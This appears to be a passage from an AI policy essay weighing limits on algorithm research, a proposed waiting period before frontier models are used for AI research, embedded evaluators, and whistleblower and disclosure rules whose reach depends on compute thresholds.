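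Restricting research on algorithms would have serious drawbacks. More efficient algorithms make useful AI cheaper and reduce its electricity use. Neuroscientists study how the cortex learns in order to treat disease, and a regulator would struggle to separate that work from research on brain-like AI. American courts have treated source code as protected speech, so a ban on publishing it would face a legal challenge. Secrecy would also remove one of the few warnings of brain-like AI, since Byrnes expects the early signs to appear in specialist papers.

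Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a narrower rule that would make companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. The wait would give evaluators time to test the model. It would also slow automated research without restricting what people may study. But it would not affect a small group of people who did the research themselves, and outsiders would need access to a company's records to check that it had waited.

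### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Much of what the public learned about AI progress in late 2026 came from people inside the companies. OpenAI chose to publish its loss figures, McCandlish revealed how little compute Claude models had used, and Anthropic let METR examine its research. Monitoring data centres would not have revealed any of this. One could argue that governments should rely less on compute and more on disclosure requirements and whistleblower protections, which can work under any paradigm because an employee can report a dangerous result whether it came from a language model, a self-play agent or an emulated mouse.

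Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants legislation to include them, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These evaluators could test unreleased models and might notice if a company's agents began to pursue a new kind of algorithm.

The legal protections are too narrow to support this argument, because they often depend on compute too. SB 53 protects employees who handle safety risks, but only at companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone at a start-up with a promising brain-like algorithm would have to rely on general employment law. Legislators could fix this by protecting anyone who reports a serious danger from AI, regardless of how their employer built it.

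Disclosure duties are harder to extend, because a regulator has to know whom to ask. Regulators currently identify most developers through chip purchases and power contracts. This would miss a few founders working on six chips, who might also have no employees to report them.
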